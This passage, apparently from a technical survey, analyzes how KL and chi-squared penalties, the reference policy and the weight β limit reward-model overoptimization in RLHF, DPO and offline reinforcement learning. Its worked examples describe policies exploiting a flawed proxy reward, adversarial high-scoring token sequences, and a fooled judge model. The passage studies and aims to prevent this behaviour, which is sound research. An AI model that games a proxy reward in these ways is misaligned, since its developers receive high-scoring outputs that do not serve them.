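Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When they added one and varied its weight, the gold reward at a given divergence did not measurably change. The penalty made the policy stop at a lower divergence, as ending the training sooner would have done. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

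However, the true reward depends on more than KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The reference resets of Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the path of training matters too.

Gao's team offers two explanations for the curves. The first is that the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, so optimization selects partly for noise. If both are Gaussian with equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the gold reward. But the gold reward would then keep rising, so noise of this kind can't explain its decline. The second explanation, to which they mainly attribute the decline, is that optimization produces responses unlike the training data, where patterns such as "longer answers are better" stop holding.

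The initial policy wrote the compared responses, so the reference and the reward data matched in this experiment, but overoptimization still occurred. The experiment doesn't measure reference error, because the gold model scores responses regardless of whether the human demonstrators would have written them.

The curve for reinforcement learning also gives a rough estimate of the value of fresh labels. If developers divide the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the predicted gold reward rises by b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same across rounds and that the rounds' distances add up to d, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

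Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can gain more than

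σ·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first limit applies because K nats are enough to pick roughly the best of e^K draws. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the others. If every response were relevant, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the second limit on the gain by only 37 percent.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they used the proxy to select from up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger proxies.

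The experiment selected or reweighted samples and did not train a policy. The theorem limits how large the gain can be but doesn't predict the decline that Gao's team saw. As in the earlier work, the same model served as the reference and generated the compared responses, so the results cover reward data that match the reference. A mismatched reference could do worse.

### Heavy-tailed reward error

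*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a small KL divergence may not limit the proxy reward at all. This can happen when the reward distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows.

Their proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of responses that score above it to c/t, for some constant c. These responses earn more than t each, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about

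(c/t)·log( (c/t) / P(reward > t) ).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the reference, for x above 1.

| Threshold | Reference probability of exceeding it | New probability | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
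| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10^15 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |

If the probability of exceeding x were exp(−x) instead, any policy would need at least 12.2 nats to achieve the same rise of 15.

The true reward need not rise. If it has a light tail, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference has almost the same average true reward. So some policies earn an enormous proxy reward and stay very close to the reference, but are only about as useful as the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

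They also prove that weakening the penalty makes the optimum's true reward grow without limit if the true reward and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. The result requires independence. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true reward but is large only when the true reward is between −1 and 1. Selecting for a high proxy score then mostly finds large errors, and the true reward never settles above 1. They think this kind of dependence explains why Gao's policies got worse even though the reward models in their own tests seem to have light tails.

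One paper tested two open reward models. The scores of one of them, the 7-billion-parameter Starling, looked light-tailed on 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, but the evidence was ambiguous on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The paper also reports a direct search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, and it would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

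A reward tail therefore depends on which policy writes the text, and a permissive reference makes the problem worse. Suppose the trusted policy's proxy rewards exceed x with probability exp(−x). The copy behaves the same way, except that one in a million of its responses is strange, and the rewards of these strange responses follow the 1/x³ law. By the cloning measure, KL(τ||π̂), the copy's error is at most about a millionth of a nat, but its rewards now have a heavy tail. If fine-tuning gives a total probability of 1 percent to strange responses that score above 1,000, the average proxy reward rises by about 15. The resulting policy diverges from the copy by 0.29 nats and from the trusted policy by about 15 nats. With a threshold of 100,000 and a probability of 0.01 percent, the divergence from the copy falls to 0.004 nats, while the divergence from the trusted policy remains about 15 nats.

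Making the strange behavior rarer helps very little, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that rarity, multiplied by the small probability that the new policy gives the behavior. A test on 16,000 sampled responses would also miss a one-in-a-million behavior about 98 percent of the time.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues note that they cannot exist if the reward has an upper limit or a light tail under the reference. A bounded reward does not prevent ordinary overoptimization, however. In the three-action example, no reward exceeds 5, yet the exploit still gets half of the probability.

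### Coverage and the chi-squared penalty

Coverage is how well the data include the responses another policy would give. The coefficient Σ π²/μ in the reward-error bound measures how well data from policy μ cover policy π, and a higher value means worse coverage. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/μ, while this coefficient averages the ratio itself. If fine-tuning raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1 percent, the response adds only 0.09 nats to the KL divergence but 100 to the coefficient, enough to multiply the reward error by 10.

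*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a chi-squared penalty. This controls reward error because the average error under π is the average over μ of the error multiplied by π/μ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average can't exceed the root-mean-square error under μ times the root-mean-square ratio, which is √(Σ π²/μ). Penalizing χ² therefore penalizes the quantity that determines how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to the new policy.

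They combine half the chi-squared divergence with the KL divergence, both with weight β. The optimum satisfies

π/π̂ + log(π/π̂) = (r − Z)/β,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. For high rewards, the ratio π/π̂ now grows roughly in proportion to r/β. With a KL penalty alone, it grows exponentially.

In the three-action example with β = 1 and the copy as the anchor, the combined penalty reduces the probability of the exploit from 49.6 percent to 4.2 percent and gives the good answer 39.7 percent. The average true reward rises from the copy's 0.30 to 0.40. A KL penalty with a β of about 3.2 would also reduce the exploit to 4.2 percent, but the good answer would then get only 35.7 percent. So part of the improvement comes from the shape of the penalty, not just its strength.

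Huang and colleagues give an example with n comparisons where this difference is much larger. The reference takes a decent action, worth 1/2, half of the time. It takes each of two rare actions with probability 1/(2n), one worth 1 and the other worth nothing. The rest of the time it takes a common action that is worth nothing. About 13 percent of datasets contain neither rare action, so the reward model may give the worthless rare action the top score. When it does, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/(2·log n) takes that action about half of the time, however large n is. With the combined penalty and β near 1/√n, the probability of that action is at most about 1/√n. Weakening the KL penalty makes the problem worse, and strengthening it keeps too much probability on the common worthless action. The paper also gives a more elaborate example in which the KL penalty fails for every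 choice of β.

Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. If β suits π*, the shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

√( (Σ π*²/π̂)·log(|Π|/δ)/n ),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The trained policy can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover others badly. The bound is loose in practice. Its constant grows as exp(2R), where R is the range of the true reward, so a range of 5 already gives a factor of 22,000.

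### When the reference only estimates the data policy

The theorem assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses. If it did, the guarantee holds even when the reference is a poor copy of human writers, because people have judged samples of its mistakes. The guarantee then concerns the reward, not how close the policy stays to the trusted policy.

The guarantee is weaker if another policy μ wrote the responses and the reference π̂ is a model fitted to them. The penalty controls Σ π²/π̂, but the reward error depends on Σ π²/μ. If π̂ never exceeds C times μ, then

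Σ π²/μ ≤ C·Σ π²/π̂,

so the reward error can be up to √C times as large as the penalty implies. This is the same one-sided condition that limits KL(π||τ), and cloning doesn't enforce it. If the trusted policy wrote the comparisons in the three-action example, C is 10,000. The policy trained with the combined penalty appears to multiply the reward error by 1.08, but the actual multiplier is 42.

A copy that is too narrow only makes the penalty unnecessarily strict, because good policies that the data cover well may look poorly covered.

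Including responses from the reference in the comparison data can help limit the reward error. If they make up a quarter of the compared responses, μ is at least π̂/4 everywhere. C is then at most 4, and the reward error is at most twice what the penalty implies, regardless of where the other responses came from.

Two papers try to rely less on knowing the data policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) treats the data policy and the reference policy as separate. It bounds the squared error of the learned reward differences, averaged over the data policy. But the bound grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible responses, so it can't be applied directly to language models.

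*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) uses an estimated reference and a model of people's preferences to estimate how often people would prefer a policy's responses to the reference's. It corrects the preference model's predictions with the recorded comparisons. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the preference model or the estimated reference is right, but this protection doesn't cover the case where both are wrong.

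### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the penalized optimum, which implies that

r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π̂(y)) + a constant.

In the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the probability that a person prefers answer w to answer l is σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Substituting the formula for r gives a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference:

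−log σ( β·log(π(w)/π̂(w)) − β·log(π(l)/π̂(l)) ).

The constant cancels because both answers are to the same prompt. The combined penalty of Huang and colleagues changes this loss only slightly, replacing each log ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm and limiting extreme values.

The original DPO paper left open whether DPO would overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it does, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fit the results for DPO and related methods well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fit about as well as Gao's formula, so the results give little reason to prefer either one.

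DPO needs the reference policy's probabilities, but developers who download a public set of comparisons often have no access to the model that wrote the answers. They can fine-tune their own model on the preferred answers first and use the result as the reference. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this as a common recommendation when the answers come from another model.

Even a perfect stand-in isn't a copy of the data policy. If both answers in each pair are independent draws from μ, the preferred answers follow the distribution

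2·μ(y)·(probability that y beats a random answer from μ).

An answer that wins 90 percent of its comparisons is therefore 1.8 times as likely under the stand-in as under μ, and one that wins 10 percent is one fifth as likely. The odds between them shift by a factor of 9. This has the same effect as an extra reward difference of 2.2β, so the stand-in already reflects some of the preference data that DPO will use again.

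Any answer is at most twice as likely under the stand-in as under μ, so C is at most 2 and the stand-in is a safe reference in theory. But a real stand-in is a neural network fitted to a finite set of preferred answers, and its fitting errors have no such limit. These errors are probably a bigger concern than the shift toward preferred answers.

Developers can avoid the stand-in by using their own model to generate new answers to the same prompts and a reward model to label them. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* tried this with pairs made from the best and worst of six answers, and with pairs chosen at random. In several cases DPO did better with the random pairs. This may be because picking extremes moves the data away from the reference, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

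The reference can also favor the wrong answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, analyze this with the log ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's. At the penalized optimum, this log ratio equals its value under the reference plus Δr/β, where Δr is the difference in true reward. The optimum therefore favors the preferred answer only if

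log( π̂(w)/π̂(l) ) > −Δr/β.

With Δr = 1 and β = 0.1, this fails if the rejected answer is more than e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely as the preferred one under the reference. Yang and Zhang's team argues that DPO and RLHF then pursue different objectives. RLHF balances reward against the penalty, while DPO rewards only improvement over the reference.

Suppose the reference's log ratio is −12 and training raises it to −4. The DPO loss for this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.37, although the rejected answer is still 55 times as likely as the preferred one under the policy. The gradient also shrinks by more than a third, which slows further progress. The paper calls the set of such policies the "undesirable solution space" and proposes adding a constraint that pushes the policy to favor the preferred answer.

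The warning about falling loss is sound, but the claim that the objectives differ seems too strong. With unlimited comparisons and a policy flexible enough to fit them, the DPO loss is lowest when the log ratio has risen by Δr/β, which in this example takes it from −12 to −2. That is also the RLHF optimum, so both methods produce a policy that favors the rejected answer. Their results can differ when data are limited or training stops early. For instance, if each pair has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the log ratio grows, so it has no minimum at −2.

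A violation of the condition doesn't always mean that the reference is bad, either. The probability of a whole answer falls with its length. If each token has an average log probability of −0.5, an answer 100 tokens longer than another has a log probability about 50 lower. There are many more ways to write a long answer than a short one, so a good model can give a long, helpful answer far less probability than a short, poor one. The condition is more informative for answers of similar length.

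*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) raises the related concern that penalizing every departure from the model DPO is supposed to improve can cap performance. But DPO with a well-chosen penalty weight outperformed methods that use no reference, such as ORPO.

### Limiting damage without repairing the proxy

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that constraining the policy toward the reference limits optimization of the proxy but doesn't correct it. The constraint can limit real improvements as well as exploits, and the policy still learns to pursue the wrong reward. Gao's finding that the penalty acted like early stopping supports this objection, as does the theorem on heavy tails.

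Their alternative trains the policy to minimize its largest regret across all reward functions within a set distance of the proxy. Regret is how much more reward the best policy for a given reward function would get than the trained policy does. In practice, this adds a bonus to the reward of some sampled responses. On a common benchmark, the method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. A method that instead maximizes the worst-case reward reached only 0.79, because it was too cautious.

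The result shows that changing the reward signal can outperform these baselines. But the theory behind the method has no reference policy, and for each prompt its solution gives a higher-scoring response at least as much probability as a lower-scoring one. In the three-action example, it would use the exploit at least a third of the time, however unreliable the proxy is assumed to be. The copy uses the exploit 1 percent of the time. However, Wang and colleagues start training from an ordinary language model, which probably keeps the model from producing many strange responses in practice.

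Ackermann's team similarly object that the KL penalty preserves the proxy's accuracy only by limiting how much the policy can learn. Besides their experiments with reward models, they trained a small model on school mathematics with another language model as the judge. The judge had the correct answers but could still be fooled, and the true reward collapsed as the gradients grew. Penalizing large gradients prevented the collapse without a KL penalty, though it would not help if the proxy reward had a flat peak in the wrong place.

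A reference policy provides information that neither method has about which responses the demonstrators rarely gave. That information can rule out an exploit that every available reward model overrates. But the reference is an imperfect copy of the demonstrators, and the exploits most likely to survive are those that both it and the reward model get wrong. The two may share such mistakes because developers often build both from the same pretrained network.

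## Choosing the strength of the penalty

The penalty weight β is the easiest part of the method to change because adjusting it requires no new data or model. But the same copy is often too permissive in some ways and too narrow in others, and these errors call for opposite adjustments. A larger β keeps fine-tuning from amplifying the mistakes of a permissive copy when the reward is flawed, while a smaller β lets fine-tuning move further from a narrow copy to increase the reward.

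### Raising β when the reference is too permissive

In the three-action example, the copy uses the exploit in 1 percent of responses, and the reward model gives the exploit a score of 5. The table shows the optimal policy at different values of β.

| β | Exploit, anchored to the copy | Good answer, anchored to the copy | Good answer, anchored to the trusted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 1.0% | 75.4% |
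| 1 | 49.6% | 27.3% | 53.8% |
| 2 | 9.3% | 37.9% | 41.4% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 34.7% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 1.8% | 32.4% | 32.7% |
| No fine-tuning | 1.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

A larger β makes the exploit rarer, but never rarer than in the copy. The exploit has the highest proxy reward, so any amount of fine-tuning raises its probability above the copy's 1 percent. A larger β also lowers the probability of the good answer toward the copy's 30 percent. With the trusted policy as the anchor, the exploit stays below 1 percent at every β in the table.

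Only the good answer has any true value here, so the average true reward equals the probability of that answer. With the copy as the anchor, the average peaks at 0.38 when β is about 1.76, and the policy then uses the exploit 12 percent of the time. With the trusted policy as the anchor, it peaks at 0.79 when β is about 0.41. The average starts at 0.30 in both cases, so anchoring to the copy gives at most about a sixth of the improvement that anchoring to the trusted policy allows.

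If the exploit does real harm, the best β is larger, and there may be no good one. When β is large, fine-tuning changes the average true reward by about

Cov(u, r)/β,

where u is the true reward, r is the proxy, and the covariance is over the reference's own responses. In the example the covariance is 0.195, which predicts a true reward of 0.324 at β = 8, in agreement with the table. If each exploit cancels the value of about 4.2 good answers, the covariance falls to zero. If the harm is any greater, every finite β produces a worse model than the copy. A developer can estimate the covariance by asking people to score a sample of the copy's responses, provided the sample is large enough to contain the exploit.

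### Lowering β when the reference is too narrow

Suppose that one action earns Δr more than another, but the reference prefers the other. Solved for β, the condition that Yang and colleagues derive for preference pairs means that the optimal policy prefers the better action only if

β < Δr / |log ratio|.

If the reference gives the better of two actions a probability of 0.003 and the difference in reward, Δr, is 1, the log ratio of the reference's probabilities for the better and worse actions is −5.8, so β must be below 0.17 for the optimal policy to prefer the better action. The optimal policy takes the better action 0.8 percent of the time at β = 1, 31 percent at β = 0.2 and 98.5 percent at β = 0.1. As Yang's team notes, when β is too large, a policy that still prefers the worse action is the correct solution to the penalized problem, so longer training won't help.

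For discrete actions, the threshold for β falls slowly as the reference gets narrower. Cutting the probability of the better action from 0.003 to one in a million lowers the threshold only from 0.17 to 0.07. The threshold falls faster for a Gaussian reference with a quadratic reward, because it is proportional to the reference's variance. If a clone's variance is 0.01 in one state and 0.0001 in another, β needs to be 100 times smaller in the second state.

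A single β has to be below the threshold in every state where the reference makes an error that matters, so the state with the lowest threshold limits how large β can be.

### Four cases

The right adjustment depends on the reward as well as the reference.

| | Reference too permissive | Reference too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reliable | Use a small β. The reward itself makes bad actions rarer. | Keep β below the override threshold, or drop the penalty. |
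| Reward unreliable | Use a large β, and check that the result beats the unmodified copy. | No β is good. A large one preserves the copy's mistakes, and a small one follows the reward's. |

A reward is reliable here only if it is accurate on the responses the fine-tuned policy will produce and measures everything the designers care about. For example, a reward that scores style correctly is still unreliable if the designers rely on the penalty to keep the text truthful.

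A developer can find out which case applies by training policies at several values of β and having people rate fresh samples from each. The proxy reward is reliable over the range where both it and the ratings rise as β falls. If the ratings start to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising, the proxy reward is unreliable below that β. The developer can then check the reference's probabilities for known good and known bad responses, which set an upper and a lower limit on β.

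In the three-action example, suppose the developers want the good answer to be more common than the ordinary one, and the exploit to be at most a tenth as common as the ordinary one. With the trusted policy as the anchor, any β from 0.45 to just under 1.18 meets both requirements. With the copy as the anchor, β must be below 1.20 to meet the first requirement and at least 2.6 to meet the second. No β meets both, so the developers have to change the reference or the reward. Simão's team found a similar limit in offline reinforcement learning, where no setting of the algorithm removes the error of an estimated baseline.

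### Tuning β in offline reinforcement learning

The right β also depends on the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced TD3+BC, which handles this with a simple normalization. The policy maximizes

λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where Q is the estimated value and a is the recorded action. The weight λ is a constant divided by the average size of Q over a batch of data. If the value estimates double, λ halves, so the balance between value and imitation stays the same. This makes one setting usable across tasks, but it doesn't detect whether the values are right.

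The squared distance can be seen as an adaptive KL penalty. If the reference is Gaussian and β is proportional to its variance in each state, the variance cancels and leaves a squared distance. A clone's overconfidence then can't inflate the penalty, but the penalty also no longer distinguishes states where the demonstrator was consistent from states where many actions were acceptable.

*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the strength of the penalty matters. Its algorithm, ReBRAC, has one penalty weight for the policy and another for the value function. ReBRAC averaged 72.2 over three groups of D4RL tasks. Without the policy's penalty it averaged 11.4 and failed to learn most tasks. Removing the value function's penalty, or using one weight for both penalties, lowered the score by less than one point.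 Tuning the penalty weight of ordinary TD3+BC raised its score from 52.2 to 58.3, so most of ReBRAC's advantage came from other changes, such as deeper networks and normalization inside the value network.

A penalty in the value function can be much stronger than its weight suggests, because it accumulates over time. ReBRAC subtracts the next step's weighted squared distance, discounted, from each value target. If that distance is the same at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the total reduction in value is 99 times the weighted squared distance. *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Chen, 2025) analyzes a similar term and shows that strengthening it widens the gap between the learned values and the true ones. Too strong a penalty can therefore mislead the policy about which recorded actions are good.

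Tuning the penalty is also awkward because it can involve running untested policies, which this setting is meant to avoid. Tarasov's team estimated the best score a developer could expect after testing a given number of policies, each trained with a randomly chosen penalty weight.

| Tasks | ReBRAC, 1 policy tested | ReBRAC, 10 policies tested | IQL, 1 policy tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 62.0 | 75.6 | 65.0 |
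| Ant mazes | 67.9 | 79.9 | 29.8 |
| Robot hand | 44.1 | 58.6 | 53.1 |

If a developer can test only one policy, IQL, an algorithm that avoids evaluating actions missing from the data, is the better choice on two of the three groups. Even these tests are noisy. Fujimoto and Gu found that policies trained offline often had good average scores but did badly in some episodes, and that the score could depend heavily on when training stopped.

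### Weights that vary with the state

Since the right β differs between states, several algorithms learn a separate weight for each. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, train a small network that outputs the penalty weight β(s). In each recorded state, the algorithm compares the policy's log density at the recorded action with its log density n standard deviations from its mean. The weight rises if the recorded action is less likely than this threshold and falls if it is more likely. Training starts with a small n, which tightens the penalty nearly everywhere, then gradually raises n so that the penalty relaxes where the policy already stays close to the data.

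The algorithm also imitates only part of the data, either the trajectories with high returns or the actions with above-average estimated value. The researchers added both changes to TD3+BC and to CQL, an algorithm that lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data.

| Tasks | TD3+BC | TD3+BC, adaptive | CQL | CQL, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (12 datasets) | 83.4 | 93.1 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
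| Ant mazes (6 datasets) | 22.0 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 67.8 |

The gains were largest on mediocre data. TD3+BC's score rose from 58.7 to 101.6 on one dataset for the hopping robot, but hardly changed on expert data. Part of the gain comes from ignoring poor actions, but a fixed weight on the same selected data did worse, so the adaptive weight also helped. When the robots could later practice, Luo's team kept the weight network fixed and steadily scaled down its outputs. After 250,000 steps on the locomotion tasks, the adaptive version of CQL averaged 106.5, compared with 89.0 for ordinary CQL. ReBRAC uses a cruder schedule, which halves the penalty on the policy during practice and removes the one on the value function. Its average over ten tasks rose from 55.0 to 91.1, although its score on one large maze fell from 47.0 to 39.5.

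Luo's network learns its weights only in recorded states. In other states the weight depends on how the network extrapolates, as the clone's variance did in the door experiment. Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation*, instead score how familiar the policy's chosen action is. They train a network to output values near 1 for recorded state–action pairs and near 0 for random actions in the same states, then set

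weight = (1 − familiarity) × (maximum weight).

Reducing the penalty's weight for familiar actions made the penalty too weak in practice, because most actions received high familiarity scores during training. An action with a familiarity of 0.9 gets only a tenth of the maximum weight. Zhou and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores using their mean and spread in the dataset. They report competitive results on D4RL, but their method also uses a stronger policy to determine which of two actions is better, so the results don't isolate the effect of the adaptive weight.

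Both algorithms tighten the penalty where the policy strays from the data. The Gaussian process reference weakens it there, because the reference's variance grows away from the data. Weakening the penalty suits problems like the door experiment, where the robot could test unfamiliar actions, better than it suits offline learning. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in offline learning, uncertainty about both rewards and the environment's behavior remains large for actions outside the data. If the reference is uninformative about a state, the value function's estimates there are probably unreliable too.

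Suppose the value function overrates an action by 3 in a state that is missing from the data, and a suitably uncertain reference gives that action a probability of 5 percent. At β = 1, the optimal policy takes the action 51 percent of the time. If the algorithm responds to the reference's uncertainty by cutting β to 0.25, the policy takes the action almost every time. If it raises β to 4, the policy takes the action 10 percent of the time. Loosening the penalty is safe only where some source other than the reference, such as a real trial or a reliable checker, can reveal a mistake.

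### Weights that vary by comparison or token

Researchers have also tried adaptive weights in direct preference optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO uses the same β for every pair of answers, although the override threshold differs from pair to pair. *β-DPO* (2024) adjusts β for each batch of comparisons according to how strongly the current model separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and filters out extreme pairs. On four mixtures of training data, this raised the score by 7 to 20 percent relative to ordinary DPO. Using the same rule to set β separately for each pair worked less well than setting it for each batch. On one mixture, it cut the score from about 29 to 16.8, while the batch version raised it to 34.9. The paper attributes this to outliers, since a single mislabeled or unusual pair can push its own β to an extreme.

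*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* objects that a batch-level β depends on the batch size and ignores the differences between pairs that motivated the method. Its algorithm, ε-DPO, changes β slightly in each direction, checks whether the log-likelihood ratio of the two answers moves steadily with it, and then raises or lowers β for that pair. The two papers don't contradict each other, because the failure in *β-DPO* came from one particular rule for individual pairs. But both rules rely on the model's own probabilities, so neither can detect a mistake shared by the reference and the preference labels.

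Token-level weights require a choice about which tokens get more freedom, and recent papers conflict on this. *Se-DPO* (2026) frames the choice as dividing a KL budget among tokens, where a smaller β on a token lets the policy move further from the reference there and gives the token more credit for the outcome. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) constrains the most important tokens more tightly, on the grounds that they dominate the learned reward and are therefore the most exposed to overoptimization. As in the four cases, whether freedom on important tokens helps or harms depends on whether the preference signal is right about them.

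*MGE-PO* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning, sets the weight by entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. With H as the entropy at a token and H̄ as the average, the weight is

1 + 0.2·(1 − H/H̄),

limited to values between 0 and 1.5. A token with almost no entropy gets a weight of 1.2, and one with six times the average entropy gets no penalty at all. High entropy can mean that the trusted policy really does vary at that point, in which case more freedom is reasonable. It can also mean that the model has little relevant data, and the entropy alone doesn't distinguish the two.

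Such weights also change the overall strength of the penalty. As *MGE-PO* notes, the average weight doesn't determine the total penalty, because the weights can be correlated with the divergences. Suppose half the tokens have a weight of 1.2 and a divergence of 0.001 nats, and the other half have a weight of 0.8 and a divergence of 0.1 nats. The average weight is 1, but the total penalty is about 20 percent weaker than with uniform weights.

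### Penalties and budgets

A KL budget limits the divergence directly. For a given reward and reference, each budget corresponds to some β, the penalty per nat of divergence. In the three-action example with the copy as the anchor, β = 2 corresponds to a budget of 0.155 nats, and β = 4 to 0.022 nats.

A fixed β and a fixed budget have different effects when the reward changes. Suppose the reward model scores the exploit at 10 instead of 5. With β fixed at 2, the exploit's probability rises from 9.3 to 56 percent. With the budget fixed at 0.155 nats, it rises only to 10.2 percent, as if β had doubled to 4. No policy within that budget can use the exploit more than about 10.4 percent of the time, however high the exploit scores. A budget is therefore the better protection when designers don't know how badly the reward model might overrate a response.

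A penalty is better than a divergence budget at keeping the policy close to the reference when there is little reward to gain. If the rewards of all responses differ by less than 0.01, a policy trained with β = 1 hardly moves. A policy that maximizes reward within a budget uses the whole budget, even if the small differences are noise. Developers can combine the two methods by adjusting β during training to hold the divergence near a target, as Ziegler's team did.

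The effect of the limit also depends on whether it applies to each response or to an average. An average of 0.1 nats per prompt can come from 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest. On that one prompt, 10 nats is enough for the policy to make a rare response about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen's team applied a hard limit to each episode, so low divergence in some episodes could not offset high divergence in another.

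### Per-token and whole-sequence accounting

Some training programs divide the total divergence of a response by its number of tokens. A switch in behavior that adds 10 nats then adds 0.05 nats per token to a 200-token response, but 0.01 to a 1,000-token one. At the same β, longer responses can depart further from the reference policy for the same penalty, which matters for reasoning models that write thousands of tokens.

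Summing over tokens avoids this dilution but creates a different imbalance. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) divides a reasoning trace into attempts at a solution and the decisions between them, such as whether to try again. Each attempt contributes hundreds of log ratios to the sum, while each decision contributes one, so the penalty falls mostly on the wording. A 300-token attempt that diverges by 0.02 nats per token adds 6 nats to the sum, while changing a decision from 10 percent likely to certain adds 2.3. Lowering β to give the model more freedom in its wording therefore also weakens the penalty on changes to its decisions, even if the developer added the penalty to preserve them.

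### When the effective strength differs from β

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses. A common estimate, K1, is log(π/π̂) for each sampled response. Another, K3, is

π̂/π − 1 − log(π̂/π).

Both estimators average to KL(π||π̂) over responses drawn from π, and K3 usually varies less between samples. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and differentiating an accurate estimate can give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both which responses are sampled and the estimate for each response, and differentiating the estimate accounts only for the second change.

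*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating K1 produces a gradient that averages to zero. The training program reports a KL penalty, but at any β the penalty only adds noise to the gradient. The correct method is to subtract β·K1 from the reward and treat that term as a fixed number, as Ziegler's team did.

Differentiating K3, as is usual in GRPO, restrains the policy, but with a different penalty from the intended one. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly the two penalties pull on a response. The correct pull is log(π/π̂), while K3's is 1 − π̂/π, which never exceeds 1. If fine-tuning has raised the probability of an exploit from 1 percent to 50 percent, the correct pull is 3.9 and K3's is 0.98. If fine-tuning has instead made a response 100 times rarer than under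 the reference, the correct pull is 4.6 in the other direction and K3's is 99.

Tang and Munos show that K3's average gradient equals the gradient of the forward divergence, KL(π̂||π). The optimal policy then has the form β·π̂/(c − r), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula shows that this penalty gives much weaker protection in the three-action example.

| Nominal β | Exploit with the intended penalty | Exploit with differentiated K3 |
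|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 9.3% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 18.6% |

For the exploit, a nominal β of 4 is equivalent to a correctly implemented β of about 1.5. The error is worst when a permissive reference gives an overrated response a small probability, which is also when designers most need the penalty. With a narrow reference, the weaker penalty can accidentally help.

The table treats each response as one action. Language-model programs apply K3 to each token, and Tang and Munos show that the result is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. Even a correct gradient for each token's own divergence is incomplete, because it omits the token's effect on the divergence at later tokens. The full gradient multiplies the gradient of each token's log probability by the sum of the log ratios from that token onward.

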